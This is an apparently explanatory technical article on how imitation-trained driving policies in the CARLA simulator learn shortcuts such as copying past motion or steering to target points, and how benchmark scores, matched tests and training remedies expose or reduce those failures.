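# Shortcut-reliant driving policies: how simulation tests expose failures under occlusion, sensor noise and distribution shift

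## What a driving shortcut is and how simulators test for one

A driving policy is a learned program that turns sensor readings, the car's own state and a route into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle. Some policies score well in simulation by relying on a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the right action, and fail when that cue is missing. PlanT 2.0, a policy for the driving simulator CARLA, can steer around the simulator's standard construction sites. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) removed the traffic cones from these sites but left the large warning sign in the lane. PlanT 2.0 no longer avoided the sign, and its score on those routes fell from 100 to 0. Poor perception cannot explain the crashes, because the simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the true position of every object.

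PlanT 2.0 was trained by imitation learning, which teaches a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In CARLA the expert is usually a privileged program, meaning that it reads the simulator's true state instead of sensor data. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert used to train PlanT 2.0 and several other policies, has the exact positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic. Most policies trained on its driving get much less information. TransFuser++ (also called TF++ or TFv5; its successor is TFv6) uses camera images and LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns distances as a cloud of points. SimLingo uses a single front camera. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a driving policy built on a model trained on images and text, and it can describe its reasoning in words. Policies usually also receive a target point, which is a coordinate on the route ahead to drive toward, and many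 receive the car's speed or its ego history, the record of its recent positions and speeds.

The recordings pair each scene with the expert's action, but they do not show which parts of the scene the action depended on. If cones stand at every construction site in the training data, the rules "swerve at cones" and "swerve when something blocks the lane" fit the recordings equally well.

### Shortcuts, missing skill and unavoidable crashes

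The problem is much older than learned driving in CARLA. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language and medicine and describes them as one phenomenon, in which a model learns decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location rather than shape.

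Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. A rule that fails on the training data is not a solution. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Which rule counts as intended is a human judgement, but it is seldom disputed in driving, where everyone would agree that hitting a barrier is wrong.

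In driving, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. The critical cue is the part of the input that the correct action depends on, such as a pedestrian in the lane. At the construction site, the cones were the shortcut and the blocked lane was the critical cue.

To establish that a policy uses a shortcut, testers must show that it succeeds when the shortcut cue is present and fails when that cue is removed but the critical cue remains. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes TransFuser++ waiting at a traffic light, accelerating on green and turning left into an oncoming car. The policy may have lacked the skill to judge a gap in traffic, or it may have tied "green" too closely to "go". Because nobody had altered the scene, the crash alone is not enough to distinguish these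 explanations.

Some crashes aren't evidence about the policy because no driver could have prevented them. A car at 50 km/h covers two metres in about a seventh of a second, so it will hit a child who steps out two metres ahead, whatever the policy has learned. Test designers can rule out impossible scenes by running a privileged expert through them first, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did. This check is weaker when the hazard starts out hidden. Zimmerlin and colleagues show that PDM-Lite, one such expert, slows by default for a pedestrian who is still behind a parked vehicle, so its success proves only that a driver with perfect knowledge could have stopped.

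### Three changes that separate a shortcut from the right action

Occlusion means something else in the scene hides a road user or object from the sensors. The usual case is a pedestrian behind a parked van. Until the pedestrian emerges, the critical cue is absent, and the rest of the input (a steady speed, an open lane, a target point straight ahead) matches many training frames in which the vehicle kept driving. A policy that depends on those cues may keep driving for a moment after the pedestrian appears. The consequences of this delay depend on the reaction window, the time between a hidden hazard first becoming visible and its possible contact with the ego vehicle. If the window is short, the crash looks the same whether the policy responded late or had no chance of avoiding it.

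Sensor corruption covers noise, blur, dirt, lost points or a dead channel in the camera or LiDAR data. It seldom damages every input at once. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* list the speedometer and satellite positioning as sensors separate from the cameras, so a blurred image can leave speed and target point intact. The policy then loses the critical cue but keeps the shortcut, and the car may continue smoothly towards an obstacle. If the shortcut is visual, the policy can instead lose the shortcut and keep the critical cue. Zimmerlin and colleagues watched TransFuser++ move into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site. It planned a correct return while the cones were in the camera image. Once they left the image, it planned to stay in the wrong lane, although no sensor had failed and the LiDAR still registered the cones.

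Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in the test, such as an unfamiliar town, a deer in place of a pedestrian, or a construction site without cones. All sensors work and the hazard is in plain view, so only the association between cue and action has changed. This makes a shortcut easier to diagnose under distribution shift than under occlusion or corruption. Those two also remove information that any driver would need, so a failure under either one may not be due to a shortcut.

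### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording or reference without carrying out the plan. The common measure is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the recorded driver's positions. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so change the policy's next inputs.

The two kinds of test can rank policies very differently. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, ran both on the same policies. The plans of UniAD, a six-camera policy, were on average 0.73 metres from the recordings, while those of DriveAdapter, which also learned from the expert's internal features, were 1.01 metres away. In simulated driving the order reversed, with DriveAdapter finishing about 31% of the routes without fault and UniAD about 10%. One reason, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous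 Driving* (2026), is that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. A driver may pass an obstacle early or late, but only the recorded choice gets a full score.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results for eight methods and found no significant correlation between distance errors and closed-loop driving performance (−0.36, p = 0.43). A composite open-loop score that rates each plan for safety and progress correlated strongly with closed-loop performance (0.90). However, the sample was only eight methods, and some still ranked differently on the composite score than in closed-loop driving.

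The deeper reason for the disagreement is that errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step of the expert's own drives. Over T steps, the chance of at least one error is about Tε. An error may put the car in a position the expert never visited, where low training error guarantees nothing, and the policy may then err at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. For a 30-second drive with 20 decisions a second and an error rate of one in 10,000, the policy would make 0.06 mistakes on average if errors did not spread, but the worst-case bound is 36. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the policy drive, has the expert label the states it reaches with the right action, and retrains the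 policy on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes.

Compounding errors also make shortcuts harder to detect, because small steering errors can add up and cause a failure without any misleading cue. Researchers can control for this with a matched pair, which is two test scenes that differ only in the one factor being studied. Poor general driving should lower the scores in both scenes, and researchers can repeat the runs to check whether the difference between the scores is larger than chance would explain.

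### CARLA, its routes and its scores

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that responds to the policy at every step and renders new sensor data from the car's new position. Its developers run a public leaderboard, and most closed-loop research on shortcuts uses the leaderboard's scenarios and scoring rules. A scenario is a scripted event, such as a parked car pulling out or a vehicle running a red light. Three sets of routes recur in the literature. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for driving, and *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describe them as follows.

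| Route set | Routes | Average length | Scenarios | Test towns in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | 1–2 km | 5–21 per route, 7 types | Yes |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | about 150 m | 1 per route, 44 types | Yes |
| Town13 validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km | about 100 per route, 38 types | No, if researchers follow the rules |

The main metric is the Driving Score (DS), the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. In the current version 2.1 of the rules, CARLA computes that factor as 1 / (1 + the sum of all penalty points). A collision with a pedestrian adds 1.0 point, with another vehicle 0.70 and with a static object 0.60. Running a red light adds 0.40 and running a stop sign 0.25. A policy that completes 90% of a route, runs one red light and hits one construction barrier gets 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.0 penalty points, so its factor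 is 1/2 and its DS is 45.

Many published scores come from an older formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies the score by a coefficient for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Under this formula, the same drive earns 90 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 41. The old and new formulas give similar scores for a single infraction but differ more as infractions accumulate. Running ten red lights multiplies the score by 0.20 under the new rules and 0.03 under the old ones. Bench2Drive and *LEAD* both use the older formula, and CARLA advises against comparing scores across versions.

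Because the penalties were multiplied, a policy could raise its DS on long routes by stopping early. If I is the average penalty factor per kilometre and L the route length in kilometres, a policy that completes a fraction x of the route has an expected DS of about 100 · x · I^(xL), which peaks at x = −1/(L ln I). Using their estimates for TransFuser++ on the Town13 routes, I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that stopping after 1.2 km would maximise the expected DS. When they programmed the car to stop early, the DS of the version trained on all towns rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while its route completion fell from 69% to 11%. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to remove this incentive. Papers that report Town13 results often use a normalised DS instead, which counts infractions per kilometre.

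The Success Rate (SR) is a stricter measure than DS: the share of routes that the policy finishes in time and without any infraction. The best version of TFv6 in *LEAD* reached a DS of 95.2 on Bench2Drive but an SR of 86.8%, so it failed about one route in eight. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that DS alone overstates the policy's robustness.

### Why a high average can hide a shortcut

Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive test policies in the towns where they trained, and on the same types of scenario. In the terms of Geirhos and colleagues, these are new examples from the same source, which is the kind of test a shortcut passes. Bench2Drive's construction sites have cones, so a policy that responds only to cones loses no points there. Testing in a town held out of training helps, because familiarity with a town can raise scores considerably. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports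 that its model's normalised DS on the Town13 routes fell by more than half after retraining without data from that town. Part of the fall may come from the narrower training set, since Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the data. Even a new town won't expose a policy's reliance on cones if the construction sites there look the same as everywhere else. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at simple turns, excludes CARLA's benchmarks on the ground that their few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

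Averaging dilutes failures. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of its 44 scenario types. If a policy hit a static object on all five routes of one type and otherwise drove perfectly, the multiplied penalties would take 35 points off its score on each of those routes. Its average DS over all 220 routes would fall by only 0.8 points, and its SR would fall by 2.3 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise between training runs.

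A policy may be able to get a middling average DS without looking at the road. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that ignores all sensor input, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the target point. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored a DS of 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD, another well-known camera policy. Ten routes are a small sample, and the baseline's SR was only 20%, compared with 30% for both policies. Still, the results suggest that route-following alone can account for most of a DS in the low fifties. UniAD's score also depended heavily on the test software's default controller, which sometimes replaces a policy's steering with an angle towards the target point. With that replacement switched off, UniAD's DS fell to 19.8, while VAD's was almost unchanged at 52.5.

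## Why imitation training favours the car's own past motion

In most frames of a recorded drive, the expert's next action is nearly the same as the last one, so a policy trained to predict the expert can score well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. A policy that does this fails when the situation calls for a change, for example by staying stopped at a green light or holding its speed as a pedestrian steps out. Researchers have studied this problem in the CARLA simulator since 2019, and their remedies reduce it but don't eliminate it.

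### The brake light and the pedestrian

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. Policy A gets a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both match the expert closely on the recordings, but only policy B drives well on the road, because policy A has learned to brake when the light is on.

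When a pedestrian steps into the lane, the expert brakes, which turns on the brake light. In the next frame, the pedestrian is still there and the expert is still braking, but now the light is on too. The recordings therefore contain many frames in which pedestrian, light and braking occur together. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits nearly every recorded frame and fails mainly in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off. When policy A drives alone using this rule, it never starts braking, because the light stays off until it brakes.

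In the causal graph, arrows run from the pedestrian to the expert's braking in both frames, and from the braking in the first frame to the light in the second. No arrow runs from the light to the braking. The two are still correlated because the pedestrian is a common cause of both, or a confounder. De Haan and colleagues count the whole earlier scene and the earlier action as the confounder, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard itself as the hidden cause.

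An experimenter could test whether the light causes the braking by switching it on by hand and watching the expert. The expert's braking would not change, so p(brake | do(light on)) = p(brake | do(light off)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. In the recordings, however, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. Causal confusion is the failure that results when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action as if it caused that action.

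Nothing in the training objective guards against it. The basic form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, picks the policy parameters θ that minimise the total error over the recorded frames:

θ* = arg min_θ Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the input in frame i, aᵢ is the expert's action, π_θ(oᵢ) is the policy's action, and ℓ measures the difference between the two actions. The sum counts every frame equally and has no term for the reason behind an action, so a policy that brakes for the light has the same loss as one that brakes for the pedestrian in any frame where both take the same action.

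### Right in 98% of frames and unable to start

Imitation training can favour a policy that copies the expert's previous action over one that responds to traffic. Suppose the expert either brakes or accelerates in each of 1,000 frames, and switches between them in 20. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only in those 20 frames, so it is right 98% of the time. A second policy responds to traffic lights and other road users, but sometimes brakes briefly for a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. If that makes it wrong in 30 frames, it is right 97% of the time, and the copying policy has the lower training error.

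On the road, the second policy loses a little time by braking needlessly, but the copying policy stops at a red light and never moves again. During training, its "last action" was always the expert's, which switched to "accelerate" soon after the light turned green. Now the policy is copying its own last action, which is "brake" in every frame after it stops.

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that copying the previous action has the advantage when the share of frames in which the action changes is smaller than the training error of the policy that drives best. The example meets this condition because 2% is less than 3%. Steadier driving makes the condition more likely to hold by reducing the share of frames in which the action changes, and harder perception does so by raising the best driving policy's training error. They concede that the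 argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might both drive well and fit the recordings better than copying does.

Real recordings are less extreme than the invented ones, but the expert's controls still barely change in most frames. Chuang, Yang and colleagues measured the change in steering and acceleration between consecutive frames in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), using CARLA100, a 100-hour set of simulated drives. On controls that run from −1 to 1, the squared change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of frames and reached 0.1 in only 9.0%.

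A policy can copy the last action without receiving it as an input, because consecutive images show how the car has been moving. A speed reading gives much of the same information.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the expert is driving in those too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies on overhead views from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and also gave one of them the car's past positions.

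| | With ego history | Without ego history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the better validation score drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts varied widely (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), so that difference alone would be weak evidence, but the policy did worse on all three driving measures.

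### How researchers isolated the problem

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea under tighter control by adding the previous action to the policy's input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. A comparison policy had the same network and demonstrations but not the added input. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies, or never did. In Pong, the policy given its previous action had a lower validation error but also a lower game score.

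The added cue was the only difference, so it must account for the loss. The experiment cannot show how often ordinary driving data contain a cue this damaging.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in CARLA without deliberately adding a shortcut. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". A stopped car in the training data nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, because waiting at a red light takes many frames and setting off takes few. The policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle, and it often failed to restart after a stop. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

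"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" measured inertia on NoCrash, a set of CARLA routes on which any serious collision ends the attempt. It counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and in most conditions the policy drove best with only 10 hours. More recordings of the same kind add waiting as well as starts, so the imbalance between the two remains.

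Chance also affected how the policies failed. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed. One failed more often by hitting other vehicles, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Training data therefore only partly explains why a car won't restart, and a single training run is weak evidence of how prone a method is to inertia.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the wider pattern the copycat problem. They expected it wherever expert actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. To test this, they trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks, with two consecutive observations as input, and used a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the network predicted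 the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's. For Walker2D, a two-legged walker, the squared error was 0.0247 on the expert's actions and 0.0046 on the imitator's. Some imitators trained on HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved from their resting position.

Across six tasks, the imitators whose behaviour was most repetitive relative to their expert's also tended to earn the least reward. This is a correlation, and a poor policy might be repetitive for other reasons. Wen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they removed information about the last action and rewards rose.

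### What the remedies do and what they cost

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or an expert to label new situations, which is expensive, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Several fixes for copying have, however, been tested on the same benchmark, NoCrash. The table gives the percentage of routes completed in its dense traffic setting, from experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2021 and Chuang and colleagues in 2022. Every policy except the single-image one received the current image and six earlier ones.

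| Method | 2021, speed given | 2021, speed withheld | 2022, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Image history, no remedy | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Randomly hidden history | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal of the last action | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on action changes | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Prediction of the change in action | – | – | 52.0 |
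| DAgger (expert labels new states) | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

The same method scored differently in the two years, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

The simplest remedy is to withhold past frames, which removes a source of shortcuts but also information the policy needs. When the policies had a speed reading, the single-image policy beat the one with a history by almost ten percentage points. Without a speed reading, the single-image policy completed only 9.2% of routes, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car or anything around it is moving.

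A compromise is to hide the history at random during training, so the policy must sometimes manage without it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) traces this method in driving to ChauffeurNet, which was trained with its past motion randomly dropped. In the CARLA tests, randomly hiding the history made almost no difference. Withholding one signal can also lead the policy to use another as a shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned drone flight, the policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld the command, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

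**Predicting speed from the image.** Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This pushes the visual part of the network to detect things that govern speed, such as a curve or a green light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of completed routes rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. The policies in the 2021 columns of the table all trained with this extra task, so it did not prevent the weak result for plain image history.

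**Removing the last action from the features.** In 2020 Wen and colleagues trained two networks with opposing goals. The first turned observations into internal features, and the second tried to recover the last action from them. The first was trained to prevent this. Because consecutive actions are so alike, removing all information about the last action would also remove most of what predicts the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the second network the correct next action as well, so the first had to remove only the information about the last action that the next one does not share.

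For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683, but the squared error on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. The better policy therefore looked far worse by the usual validation measure. The method worked on short lists of joint positions but not on camera images, and in the 2022 CARLA test it did slightly worse than using no remedy.

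**Weighting the frames where the action changes.** Wen and colleagues' 2021 method first trains a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. The frames where its predictions are far off are probably those where the expert responded to something, so they get more weight when the driving policy is trained. If each of the 20 change frames in the invented example counted ten times, copying would have an error of 200/1,180, or 17%, while the policy that responds to traffic would have an error of 30/1,180, or 2.5%.

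In CARLA, this raised the success rate by about ten points over plain image history, but with a speed reading it only matched the single-image policy. Putting too much weight on the changes hurt performance, and some policies then failed even to stay in their lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method could amplify errors in the recordings, because a wrongly recorded action is hard to predict and would get extra weight.

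Chuang and colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first receives the image history and learns to predict the difference between the next action and the last one. The second receives the current image and the first part's internal features, and chooses the action. The last action is little help in predicting when the action will change, so the first part is much less likely to learn to store it. The network also blocks the second part's training from altering the first, since that could bring the shortcut back.

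This gave the best result in the 2022 column, 52.0%, but required a more complicated network. Neither half works alone, and two attempts to drive with only the history part completed no routes.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying directly. They took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The plain history policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of these frames, compared with 22.96% for the policy trained with extra weight on action changes and 16.18% for the split policy. Since the current image stayed the same, the altered history must have caused the switch. But some of the stopping may reflect the unusual input more than copying, because training data rarely show a car at rest on an open road.

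*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites work that rejects causal confusion as the explanation for the policy's failures and blames the shift between the situations the expert visited and those the policy reaches. The two accounts overlap, since copying past motion does no harm until the policy drives for itself. But if unfamiliar situations were the only problem, the best remedy should be DAgger, which adds expert labels for the situations the policy reaches. In the 2021 test with a speed reading, 120,000 such labels raised the success rate by only two points, while reweighting the existing data raised it by ten. DAgger did much better on the simpler robot tasks when it had enough labels, so the evidence is mixed.

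Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, offer a theory that helps explain why history can both help and mislead a policy. History can help the policy infer hidden causes that the expert knows about but the policy's input omits. Other hidden causes are disturbances unknown even to the expert, and these create misleading links between past and present. Their method separates the two by using only older history, assuming that a disturbance fades after a known number of steps. They tested it on simulated robots and a toy pricing task, not on driving.

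A remedy can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but is more likely to hit something. They therefore judged their CARLA policy by the sum of the two failure rates, and reported at least 75% less inertia and 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. DAgger shows the same trade-off in the 2021 results. It drove faster than the reweighted policy (18.5 against 14.9 km/h) but had more collisions (60 against 43).

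### Using human gaze as a guide

Another approach is to record where the expert looks. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking while people played Atari games and drove in CARLA. The method builds a map for each image by marking the gaze point as a blurred spot and adding gaze points from shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just looked at. Training minimises the usual imitation error plus a penalty for mismatch between this map and the areas where the network's last image-processing layer is most active. The trained policy needs no eye tracker.

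The Atari experiments covered 15 games and, following de Haan, displayed the last action on screen as a number. Gaze training improved scores over plain behaviour cloning by 13.0% on average in the normal games and by 27.1% with the misleading number present. One would expect the larger gain if gaze training steers the network away from a cue that players ignore.

For CARLA, the researchers chose ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed likely to cause confusion and recorded 71 minutes of driving. The Driving Score improved by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one policy per method, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

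Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that they did not design the method for the copycat problem. The Atari number sits in a corner where nobody needs to look, but a car's past motion is visible across frames in the same view of the road that reveals hazards. Recording gaze is also a practical burden, though in two Atari games the method still did reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data.

### The same past with a different goal

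A policy that copies the car's past motion can do well on ordinary test recordings, because that motion usually fits where the car goes next. A car that has been slowing towards a left turn, for example, usually turns left. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) paired the same past motion with different destinations. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, kept the first second of each, and searched the lane map for other places the car could have gone by driving straight, turning or changing lanes. This expanded the set to about 9,096 scenes.

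MTR, a model that predicts paths from a map and one second of past movement, was tested in closed-loop simulation. Another version combined MTR's internal features with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Figures are percentages of scenes.

| Planner and test set | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, original goals | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
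| MTR, expanded goals | 20.6 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 61.3 |
| MTR choosing the path nearest the goal, expanded goals | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| MTR with reinforcement learning, original goals | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| MTR with reinforcement learning, expanded goals | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

Much of the fall from 51.0% to 20.6% has a simpler explanation than copying. MTR follows the path it assigns the highest probability and doesn't use the goal, so moving the goal doesn't change its path. Zhou and colleagues call that comparison unfair and use the third row instead, where the planner follows whichever of its six predicted paths ends nearest the goal. Its 30.8% is still well below the original figure, but the new goals may be harder to reach, and possibly none of the six paths leads there. A cleaner test of copying would change the car's past motion and keep the goal fixed.

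The combined planner reached far more of the new goals, partly because it received the goal as an input. It also collided or left the road in 49.1% of the expanded scenes, twice the rate of the imitation planner in the third row (24.5%).

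## Training experiments on the expert's extra knowledge and on route guidance

A policy can fit the recordings by copying past motion instead of attending to the road, and a privileged expert can create other shortcuts. When the expert PDM-Lite brakes for a pedestrian still hidden behind a parked van, the recording pairs the braking with an image of a van and an open lane. The policy trained on the recording (the student) cannot see the pedestrian, so training can only link the braking to something else in the input. Researchers have tested this by changing what the expert knows, or how the student receives its route, and then retraining the student.

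### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Suppose an expert drives past 100 parked vans, and pedestrians are about to step out from behind ten of them. The expert brakes to a stop for those ten before any camera could show the danger, and passes the other 90 at 30 km/h. If all 100 scenes look the same to the student, and training penalises the squared error in speed, the student minimises its error by choosing the average speed every time. That average is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 km/h, which is far too fast for the ten vans with pedestrians behind them and needlessly slow for the rest.

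In general, the best imitation available to the student is

π(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) π_E(a | s)

Here o is the student's input, s is a possible true state of the scene, and π_E(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in that state. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of navigation models that search for objects, likewise describes the imitation gap as a result of averaging the expert's actions over information the student lacks. More recordings of the same kind don't supply that information. *RAIL* (2026), which also deals with tasks outside driving, calls the gap irreducible in such settings and trains the teacher to suit the student.

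Real scenes are never exactly alike, so the network can learn a shortcut from incidental differences between them. If most of the ten pedestrians happened to appear on one street, the network could lower its training error by braking there. The car's falling speed is another such cue, like the brake light in de Haan's example.

Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the expert, PDM-Lite, to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about four metres from a pedestrian who was now easier to see. Policies trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions stayed the same. The policies probably improved because the expert's braking now coincided with a visible person in front of the car.

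They also describe a night-time turn in which TransFuser++ hit a pedestrian who became clearly visible only in the headlights, a couple of frames before the crash. The expert would have braked earlier, so its recordings contained no examples of braking that late. This was a single case, and the pedestrian may have appeared too late for any driver to stop.

Nguyen and colleagues divide the mismatch between expert and student into three gaps:

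- **Visibility:** the expert responds to road users outside the student's view, including those behind other objects.
- **Uncertainty:** the expert has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can safely turn through a narrow gap in traffic. A student that copies the manoeuvre has to estimate those speeds from its sensors and may misjudge the gap.
- **Intent:** the expert follows a detailed path, while the student usually receives a single target point and must work out the manoeuvre from that.

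### The target-point shortcut

CARLA places target points along the centre of the lane. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why policies that used these points could complete long routes. The policies had trained on fixed recordings and had never practised recovering from mistakes, so their steering errors should have compounded.

The researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++. One received the next target point, on average about 30 metres from the previous one, while the other received a command such as "turn right at the next intersection", which doesn't specify where the lane is. They also trained the command version with extra images from a camera shifted by up to one metre and rotated by up to five degrees, so that the policy would learn to steer back to the lane. The table gives averages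 over three trained models, each driven three times on 16 routes in towns not used for training.

| Route input | Shifted images | DS | Route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

The DS varied by eight or nine points between training runs in two of the three conditions, so the difference in DS is weak evidence. The differences in route completion and deviations are much clearer.

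To find the cause, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes. Policies with target points planned a path straight to the nearest point, which brought the car back to the lane centre. The version with commands once got stuck on the pavement after the researchers steered it there. The expert's path always passes through the target points, so the rule "head for the point" fits every recording. Following this rule also corrects accumulated steering error whenever a point is nearby.

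The same rule fails when the point is far away around a bend. In a held-out town at night, both TransFuser and another policy, TCP, planned paths that cut across the turn and into the opposing lane. TransFuser also produces a top-down map of the road as a side task, and that map was quite accurate in the failed turn, so its perception network had located the road even though the planned path didn't follow it.

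Jaeger and colleagues suspected global average pooling, which averages the network's top-down grid of features into a single list of numbers and so discards their positions. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, a module that can draw on individual cells of the grid. Collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and adding the shifted images reduced them to 0.10. The average DS rose from 39 to 43 with the decoder, and to 49 with the shifted images added.

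These changes became part of TransFuser++, which works as follows:

1. One network processes the camera image and another processes the LiDAR points, arranged as a top-down grid. The two exchange information and produce an 8 × 8 grid of features.
2. A transformer decoder combines this grid with the car's speed.
3. A small recurrent network, or GRU, starts from the target point and turns the decoder's output into a path of points one metre apart.
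4. A separate output gives a probability for each of several target speeds.
5. Conventional controllers convert the path and the average speed, weighted by those probabilities, into steering, throttle and brake.

The averaging in the last step can reduce collisions, because the car slows down when the predicted probabilities are split between stopping and driving on. On the held-out towns, a version that always chose the most probable speed had 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.83 for the weighted average.

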